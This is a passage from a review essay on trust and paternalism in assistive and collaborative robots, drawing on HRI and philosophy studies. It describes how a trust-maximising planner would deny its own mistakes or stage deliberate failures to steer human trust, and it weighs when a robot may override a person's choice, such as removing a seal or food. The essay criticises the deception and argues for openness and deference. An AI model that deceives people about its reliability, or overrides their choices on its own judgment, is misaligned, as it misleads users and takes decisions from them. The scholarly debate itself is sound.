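The plan can also treat what the robot says as an action. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), people in a simulated hospital chose between sending a robot to deliver medicine and steering it themselves. One in four deliveries failed, and the robot then gave one of four kinds of message. The estimates below come from 16 people.

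| After a failed delivery, the robot | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Explains briefly | 0.83 | 0 |
| Explains in detail and describes a remedy | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apologises and promises to do better | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Denies that it made a mistake | 0.88 | 0 |

A successful delivery restored low trust with a probability of 0.21, twice as often as the best message did. Every failure came with a message, so the study can't show whether any message works better than silence. The small sample also makes the differences uncertain.

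A planner that maximised trust using only these estimates, though, would deny its mistakes to anyone who still trusts it. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault, but the planner would need an explicit rule to follow that advice, because the estimates don't distinguish true denials from false ones. At the pump tray, a robot could keep a worker's trust by insisting that a sound seal was cracked, especially if the seal is already in the scrap chute.

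Trust also can't substitute for performance in the robot's plan. In the pilot experiment reported in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, people trusted the robot that offered help more than the one that waited for requests, but their accuracy didn't reliably differ between the two.

### Steering trust or stating reliability openly

The best argument for steering trust is the case of the wine glass. A person who trusts the robot too much is about to let it break the glass, and the robot could prevent that by deliberately dropping a few bottles first. If the object were a pan of hot oil, many people would accept the trick, provided that the robot had no other way to stop the person from relying on it.

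Some ways of steering trust involve no deception. When the robot starts with the bottles, the person sees it actually lift them. But this evidence can still mislead. The trust-POMDP represents trust as one number for the whole robot, so success with sealed bottles also makes people more willing to let it take the glass. That was harmless in the experiments because the robot never dropped anything. If a robot were good with bottles but bad with glasses, starting with the bottles would lead people to trust it with the glass more than they should.

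Deliberate failure has the reverse problem. The robot corrects the person's belief about the glass by giving them a false belief about the bottles. They may then carry bottles that the robot could have moved safely, which is a serious drawback for someone who has the robot because lifting is difficult. The method also works only while people don't suspect it. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them on purpose, but anyone who discovers a staged failure has reason to expect more, and can no longer judge the robot's abilities from its real failures.

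A plain statement can adjust trust more precisely. According to *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020), a robot can help calibrate people's trust by sharing its capabilities, limitations and confidence. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) describes spoken, visual, audible and physical cues that a robot can use to lower excessive trust. For example, a robot that says "I can carry the bottles, but I drop most glasses" can lower a person's excessive trust in it with glasses without lowering their trust in it with bottles.

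A robot that can steer a person's trust by failing on purpose already knows enough to be open about its reliability. Its planner can time the failure well only if it knows that the robot drops nine glasses out of ten, and the robot could tell the person that instead. If the figure is wrong, both methods will mislead people, but a person can question a statement more easily than a staged accident.

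Statements do fail in other ways. People may not hear them, may not read them (as probably happened with some of the screen messages in the virtual warehouse), or may not know what to do with a percentage. None of these experiments compared an open statement with a deliberate failure, so the case for openness is based on how each method affects people's beliefs, not on measured accidents.

Openness can also put the robot at a disadvantage when its interests conflict with the person's. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive in a simulator while an automated car repeatedly tried to merge into their lane. One version of the car was predictable and tended to give way, one was deliberately hard to predict, and one switched between the two.

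| Automated car | Median trust (1–7) | What drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | Increasingly refused to let it in |
| Switching | 3 | Gave way about as much as to the unpredictable car |
| Unpredictable | 2 | Gave way more than to the predictable car |

Drivers took advantage of the car they trusted most. That car was also the most accommodating, so the trust ratings may reflect this as well as its predictability. In a separate simulation, Mun and colleagues tested a predictable, assertive car, and the simulated drivers exploited it about as much as the accommodating one.

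Two drivers who want the same gap have a reason to be unpredictable. The robot at the tray has much less reason, because it and the worker share the goal of a pump that doesn't leak, and the worker gains nothing by exploiting it. The robot can use its estimate of trust to decide when to ask or to show the worker the crack, while its designer leaves staged failures and false denials out of its list of actions. Even an arm without a voice can act honestly with the wine glass by stopping short of it, switching on a light and waiting for the person to take the glass.

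## When is an override paternalistic, and can it be justified?

A robot can be completely open about its reliability and still take the seal out of pocket 3 against the worker's will. The override is paternalistic if its designers intended it for the worker's own good, and many people object to that even when the robot is right about the seal. An override meant to protect whoever will use the pump is easier to defend.

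### What philosophers mean by paternalism

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good can justify warning or persuading them, but not forcing them. In Mill's example, if a man steps onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe and they have no time to warn him, they may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, they should warn him and let him decide, since only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who can't think clearly at the time.

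The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's freedom of action for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Many later writers start from this definition, and *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* applies it to an assistive robot called ROB-IN. Every override interferes with a choice without the person's agreement at that moment, so whether it is paternalistic depends mainly on the reason for it. An override may also lack agreement without going against the person's will, as when a worker who would have said "oh, thanks" never agreed to the removal but doesn't object to it.

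The word "only" makes the definition too narrow, because a robot's designers seldom have a single reason for an override. Removing a cracked seal saves the worker some rework, the employer a complaint and the customer a wet floor, so the definition, read strictly, would not apply. A more useful test is whether the other reasons would be enough to justify the override by themselves. If they would, nobody needs to appeal to the worker's own good.

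In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist interferes only when a choice isn't voluntary enough, for instance because the person is confused or misinformed, or when a brief delay is needed to find out whether the person knows what they are doing. A hard paternalist also interferes with choices that a well-informed adult has made freely. Feinberg doubted that soft paternalism is really paternalism, since it protects people from things they haven't truly chosen.

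Dworkin made a different distinction, between interfering with a person's means and interfering with their ends. If a driver values safety above all but doesn't bother with a seat belt, a law that requires one corrects the driver's means. If the driver cares more about comfort than safety, the same law overrules the driver's ends.

The two distinctions are independent of each other. Suppose a household robot takes a sweet biscuit away from someone with diabetes.

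| | Soft: the choice isn't fully voluntary | Hard: the choice is informed and free |
|---|---|---|
| Means | The person wants stable blood sugar and thinks the biscuit is sugar-free | The person wants stable blood sugar and thinks one sweet biscuit won't matter |
| Ends | The person has a high fever and says their health no longer matters | The person has decided that sweet food is worth some risk |

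The override is easiest to defend in the top left cell and hardest in the bottom right. The robot cannot tell the four cases apart from its camera footage alone, because the footage shows the same hand picking up the same biscuit in each.

### When the paternalist is a robot

Robots don't intend to do people good, as human paternalists do, so Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) use the term *robot-mediated* paternalism in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*. By their definition, it occurs when a robot is involved in an action that somebody intends for the user's benefit, but whose objective the user either doesn't know or doesn't want. They argue that we should judge the robot's behaviour as part of the human-led design process that produced it.

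A robot can interfere through its goal or through how it pursues that goal. Someone who does not want to change their diet may receive a robot whose only purpose is to promote healthy eating. Someone else may want to eat better but object when the robot alerts them to every lapse or collects data on their routines.

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of María, whose stroke affected her memory, vision and balance. She lives alone and refuses both a nurse and assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she dislikes the idea. If Matthew imposes the robot on her, its presence is paternalistic, and so is every alert it sends without her consent. Neither the robot's presence nor its alerts undo an action María has chosen, so a robot can be part of paternalism without overriding anyone.

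This definition is broader than Dworkin's, because it is enough that the user doesn't know the objective. If the robot slid the bin of suitable seals closer to steer the worker, and nobody had told the worker why, that would count. This breadth helps the definition cover hidden influence, but it would also cover a cobot that slows down near people's hands if a new worker hadn't yet learned why it does so, and few people would call that paternalistic.

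Placing responsibility in the design process also changes who must answer for a wrongful override. An engineer chose how sure the robot must be before it removes a seal, and a manager decided whether workers may change that setting. Ghosh and colleagues propose looking for paternalism at three levels: inequalities of power among the people involved, decisions made from the first design to the robot's withdrawal, and the interaction itself. They plan a checklist of questions for designers and reject fixed rules because the right answer depends heavily on the situation.

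### Why disabled people face it more often

Ghosh and colleagues use the term *ableist paternalism* for help based on the mistaken assumption that people need helping, saving or tutoring just because they are disabled. It includes giving unwanted help, treating adults like children, and dismissing their decisions because they supposedly don't know what they need. Such help can be well meant. A designer who thinks of disability as a defect to repair is more likely to build a robot that behaves this way.

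The designer may also never have consulted the people who would use the robot. Naba Rizvi, an autistic computer scientist, analysed 142 papers on human-robot interaction with her colleagues. She says in UC San Diego's *computer science researchers are getting it wrong when it comes to autism* that nearly 90% of researchers who develop robots for autistic people didn't ask them whether they needed the technology. Ghosh and colleagues cite the stair-climbing wheelchair, which is impressive but impractical and leaves the building inaccessible, as another product of outsiders' assumptions.

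Interference has more power over someone who physically depends on the robot, as when a robotic wheelchair takes its user somewhere they don't want to go. How much this matters depends on who else is around. *Relational autonomy with robots* (2026), a study of meal-assistance robots in a palliative care hospital, treats patients' autonomy as a matter of their whole network of care, not just their relationship with the robot. A patient whose feeding arm takes the wrong food away could call a nurse, but someone eating alone at home might have to go without.

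Designers can also impose a goal that sounds respectful, such as independence. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers and found that assistive technologies mostly aim at independence, although many disabled people value interdependence, in which people rely on one another. A robot that held back help so that its user would learn to cook alone could be just as paternalistic as one that took over the cooking.

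Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes requires overriding a disabled person, as when someone with dementia is about to come to harm, and they don't say what Matthew should do if he and María can't agree. But the justification has to come from the overridden person's situation at that moment. *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* similarly argues that nothing in the circumstances of ROB-IN's intended users would justify setting aside the presumption that they can decide for themselves.

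### Five cases

The definitions give clear answers in some cases and not in others.

| Override | Whose good is the reason? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot returns a misplaced block under a shared goal | The team's | Hardly |
| The robot removes a cracked part that could injure somebody else | Other people's | No |
| The robot removes unhealthy food | The person's | Yes |
| The robot takes over from a disabled person who prefers a slower method | The person's, according to the designer | Yes |
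| The robot corrects a person who agreed to this in advance | Whatever the person agreed to | Not unless the person now objects |

In the Waterloo experiment, participants shared the robot's goal of a correct pattern. When the robot sent back a green block that belonged elsewhere, it corrected their means of reaching that goal without overriding the goal itself. Most of them had probably forgotten the colour, so this was soft paternalism at most. That judgement would change if a participant had put the block there on purpose, for example to test the robot, and the robot had removed it to spare them embarrassment.

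The cracked part falls under Mill's exception for harm to others. If the pump carries hot water and the seal could burst and scald a customer, the worker has no right to insist on using the part. But if the only person at risk is the worker, who will test the pump at the bench, removing the part against the worker's wishes is paternalistic. Designers could abuse this distinction, because almost any mistake affects somebody else a little. The risk to others has to be serious enough to justify the override without counting the worker's own good. An override that isn't paternalistic can still be wrong, for instance if the robot raises so many false alarms that most of the parts it scraps are sound.

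On a poster about their work, Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robot that physically removes unhealthy food. If an adult knows what is in the food and wants it anyway, removing it is hard paternalism about ends. If the person asked the robot for help with a diet, the goal is their own and the objection is to how the robot helps, since it could have suggested a recipe instead. If the food contains nuts and the person is allergic but hasn't read the label, they are unaware of the danger, like the man on the bridge.

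Who owns the robot may also matter. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll about two fictional patients, a 68-year-old alcoholic named Emma and a man or woman who overeats. Respondents' answers depended on whether the robot belonged to the patient or to somebody else, such as a doctor or a relative. Ownership is a plausible reason for the robot to refuse to fetch Emma a drink, because its owner can decide what it is used for. It is a much weaker reason for taking away a drink she has poured herself, because the robot's owner doesn't own the drink and has no right to decide how Emma spends her evening.

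Suppose a man who can use only one hand needs ten minutes to make a sandwich, and a robot takes the knife and finishes in one. He never said he wanted to save time, and he may enjoy the work or want to keep up the skill. Even if the designer sees the saved time as a benefit, the robot interferes with the man's ends on the assumption that everyone wants to finish sooner. If the same robot would not interrupt a slow cook with two working hands, the paternalism is also ableist.

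### Agreeing in advance

An override is hardest to classify when the person agreed to it in advance. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. When they refuse to untie him, they act against what he wants now but follow what he decided earlier with a clear head. A worker who knows they get careless after lunch might give a cobot a similar instruction.

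If the worker says nothing when the robot later removes a seal, the removal is still an override but hardly paternalistic, because the robot is carrying out the worker's own policy. But if the worker objects, a robot on a factory floor should normally defer, because the worker may have noticed something that nobody foresaw when the worker gave permission, such as an approved substitute part. The robot should follow the earlier decision only if the worker asked for protection against exactly this kind of second thought, and even then somebody other than the robot should be able to stop the override.

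Advance consent justifies an override only to the extent that the person understood what they were agreeing to. A worker who agrees that the robot may "remove cracked seals" probably assumes that every seal it removes will be cracked. If the robot acts when it is only 53% sure, it will also remove many sound seals, which the worker hasn't agreed to. The request for consent should include the false-alarm rate and what happens to a removed part. Consent also means little if the worker would lose their job for refusing.

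*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) separates customisation, in which the user sets the robot's behaviour, from adaptation, in which the robot starts the change. Only customisation can express advance consent. A robot that learns that a worker rarely puts parts back, and so begins to remove more of them, is acting on a prediction without the worker's permission. But Andriella and colleagues note that customisation disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical knowledge to adjust settings, and that the settings change only when the user returns to them. Someone may live for years under a rule they chose on the first day. A robot could ask the person to review their settings every few months, and after any override that they reversed.

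### The argument for overriding

Without advance consent, a defender of overriding has to show that the override serves the person's own aims. The argument has five premises:

1. The person wants the goal.
2. The choice would defeat that goal.
3. The robot has strong enough evidence of both.
4. No milder means would work.
5. The person would agree to the override if they knew what the robot has detected.

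If all five premises are true, the robot may override the choice. A defender of hard paternalism could drop the first and last premises, but would then have to explain why the designer's view of a good life should prevail over the user's.

People rarely have just one goal, so even the first premise is less secure than it looks. The worker wants a pump that doesn't leak, but a trainee may also want to find the crack without help in order to learn how to spot the next one. An experienced worker may not care much about the pump and be there for the wages. A designer can rely only on goals that the person has stated or accepted, such as the order sheet, and let them add others, such as "I'm training today". If the worker is there for the wages, the override enforces the employer's standard. That may be legitimate, but the employer should then defend it as a work instruction and not as a favour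 to the worker. The first premise is easiest to establish for narrow jobs with a written specification. At home, where tasks such as making breakfast have no written specification, it will often be a guess.

As for the second premise, many choices make a result worse without defeating the goal. A leaking seal defeats the purpose of a pump, but a slightly scratched housing doesn't. If designers count anything short of the best result as defeating the goal, the robot could correct almost everything a person does. They can avoid this by listing in advance which outcomes count as failure, as the inspection criteria for the kitting tray do. The robot would then leave decisions about scratches to the worker unless the order forbids them.

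The third premise concerns evidence, and Mill's standard is much stricter than the cost rule's. He would let bystanders seize the man only if the danger is certain, while the cost rule could have the robot take a seal that is probably sound. Mill's reason was that a person may accept a risk for motives that outsiders can't judge. The robot would therefore need evidence about the worker's reasons as well as the crack, and a camera provides little evidence of those reasons. But a robot that waited for certainty would let every leaking pump through, because nobody is ever quite certain. A reasonable compromise is to demand stronger evidence when the override is harder to reverse.

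The fourth premise will usually be false, since the robot could warn or ask. Critics may conclude that the argument is useless in practice, but its defenders can reply that overrides ought to be rare, reserved for moments such as the one before the glue sets. It is also hard to say which means are milder. Ghosh and colleagues point out that paternalism includes covert influence, such as nudging someone towards a choice without their noticing. A hidden nudge uses less force than an arm across the pocket, but the worker can see the arm and complain about it. A means should count as mild only if the person can notice and refuse it. Secretly lowering someone's trust in the robot to change what they do would fail this test.

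The last premise replaces actual consent with imagined consent, and a confident designer can imagine people agreeing to nearly anything. Asking people afterwards is one way to test the premise. The philosopher Eva Kittay holds that care is good only if the person who receives it endorses it, explicitly or implicitly, which would mean that good care is never paternalistic. Engster (2026) argues in *Does Care Need Completing?* that this attempt to separate care from paternalism has many problems. One difficulty for a robot is that the endorsement comes after the override and so can't guide it. Another is that overrides may produce the endorsement. The philosopher John Christman points out that whether someone is autonomous can depend on what the paternalist does. A person whose robot corrects every step may stop forming views about how to do the task, and will then agree with every correction.

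Later agreement is still worth collecting because it helps show whether the designer guessed correctly. If workers regularly put the seals back or say they would have refused, the premise is false for them and the robot should stop. Silence is weaker evidence, especially from someone who can't reach the seal. A designer should also check whether people can still explain why a correction was right, since they can't if they have stopped thinking about the task.

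Even if all five premises hold, it might still matter that a robot is intervening. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* draws on accounts of blame and resentment by the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and P. F. Strawson to argue that people can have a kind of reason for acting that robots lack. Some acts would then be permissible for a human but not for a robot, and paternalism is the main example. The idea is plausible for close relationships. A woman may accept it when her sister hides the wine, partly because they can quarrel about it and make up, but she has no such relationship with a machine. People designed the machine, but they are strangers to her. The objection has less force against an override that merely prevents a mechanical mistake, because someone who wants a dry floor doesn't need a friendship with whoever removes the cracked seal.

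### Can saved time ever be enough?

A slow choice seldom satisfies the second premise. The worker who walks to the far shelf for each seal still ends up with a good tray. If the walk takes 20 extra seconds and the worker makes it 60 times a day, the robot could save 20 minutes a day by taking over. That saving matters, but mainly as a reason to tell the worker about it, since the worker may have a reason for the choice, such as a sore shoulder, or may simply like the walk.

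Slowness also undermines the fourth premise. A slow plan leaves time to talk almost by definition, whereas a bad seal may leave only half a second for a warning. For example, a woman packing for a trip may be folding her clothes so carefully that she will miss her train. Her goal includes leaving on time, so her choice would defeat it. But a robot can say "you'll miss the 8:40, shall I pack the rest?" in about three seconds, so it doesn't need to grab the suitcase. Grabbing it might be justified if she couldn't hear the robot and the taxi was about to leave, but the reason would then be to keep her from missing the train, not to save minutes.

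Saving a person time they haven't asked to save doesn't seem enough, by itself, to justify an override. A worker who doesn't care which pocket comes first loses nothing if the robot changes the order and saves five minutes, but the robot can't know without asking whether a worker cares. Once the worker has said "do it however you like", the change is no longer an override. If the change saves time for somebody else, such as an employer or a waiting colleague, the override isn't paternalistic and has to be justified by that person's claim.

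### What people accept

Members of the public seem to accept robot intervention most readily in emergencies. For *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) exhibited posters of four dilemmas in Karlsruhe, Germany. Visitors chose what a robot should do and wrote the consequences on sticky notes, 65 in total. In one dilemma, a child runs into the road, and the robot can either stop the child or inform the parents. Many visitors wanted it to act at once. In another, two children are fighting at school. Visitors hesitated more over this one and suggested that the robot watch, give a warning or fetch an adult. Mital and colleagues infer that acceptance depends on the danger and on whether people think the robot can interpret the situation.

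Mital and colleagues couldn't count the visitors' choices because people didn't consistently use the note colours meant to show which option they chose. The road dilemma also concerns a child, whom even Mill would let others protect. In the one dilemma about an adult's everyday task, an elderly woman struggles to find change at a supermarket checkout. The robot can either help her pay or ask other customers to, so neither option lets her carry on alone.

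Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, came closer to addressing the conflict between an adult's choice and their own good. They interviewed 23 people at a nursing home (residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders) about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and guide them there. Therapy is good for the residents, but some will refuse to go.

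All the groups agreed that the resident should have the final say, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade them before it gave up. As one relative put it, "It should motivate but not decide." Caregivers and therapists already try to persuade residents at least twice. Two relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, as long as it was polite. The residents were more interested in choosing which of the robot's services to use, and some preferred to walk back to their rooms alone.

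This last wish divided people. One caregiver said that some residents can't judge the danger and shouldn't be allowed to return alone, adding, "In this case, safety comes first." So autonomy didn't take priority over care in every question of safety. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that designers look for ways to keep residents safe without making them feel they have lost their independence. A robot could, for example, follow at a distance and call for help if the resident fell, though some residents might find that just as intrusive.

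Only five of the 23 participants were residents, and all 23 had ties to the same home. But Heather Draper and Tom Sorell found something similar in earlier focus groups with older people and their carers in several countries. Participants put autonomy above the other values except when safety was at risk. That exception could leave little room for autonomy, because a worried carer can find some danger in almost any walk down a corridor. The caregiver's reason, that some residents can't assess the danger, supports soft paternalism towards those residents, but it doesn't justify stopping a resident who understands the risk of a fall and wants to walk anyway.

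Carers don't always agree with one another either. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which an older person asked a robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where it used its camera to detect falls. Medical staff wanted the robot to respect the request at once, but caregivers thought observation was part of their duty. The designers then had the robot analyse the positions of people's joints instead of storing camera images. So an override that seems necessary for safety may depend on a technical choice that the designers can revise.

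In the largest of the studies, *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), 305 participants responded to 23 everyday scenarios in which AI software assistants took more or less initiative. Participants broadly accepted what Mihale-Wilson calls soft paternalism, which here seems to mean gentle help rather than Feinberg's test of whether a choice is voluntary. They consistently resisted fully autonomous actions by the assistants, although they didn't always see these actions as reducing their own autonomy. They may have worried about mistakes or disliked finding a decision already made. A designer who asked users only whether an override would reduce their autonomy could therefore miss some overrides they would refuse.
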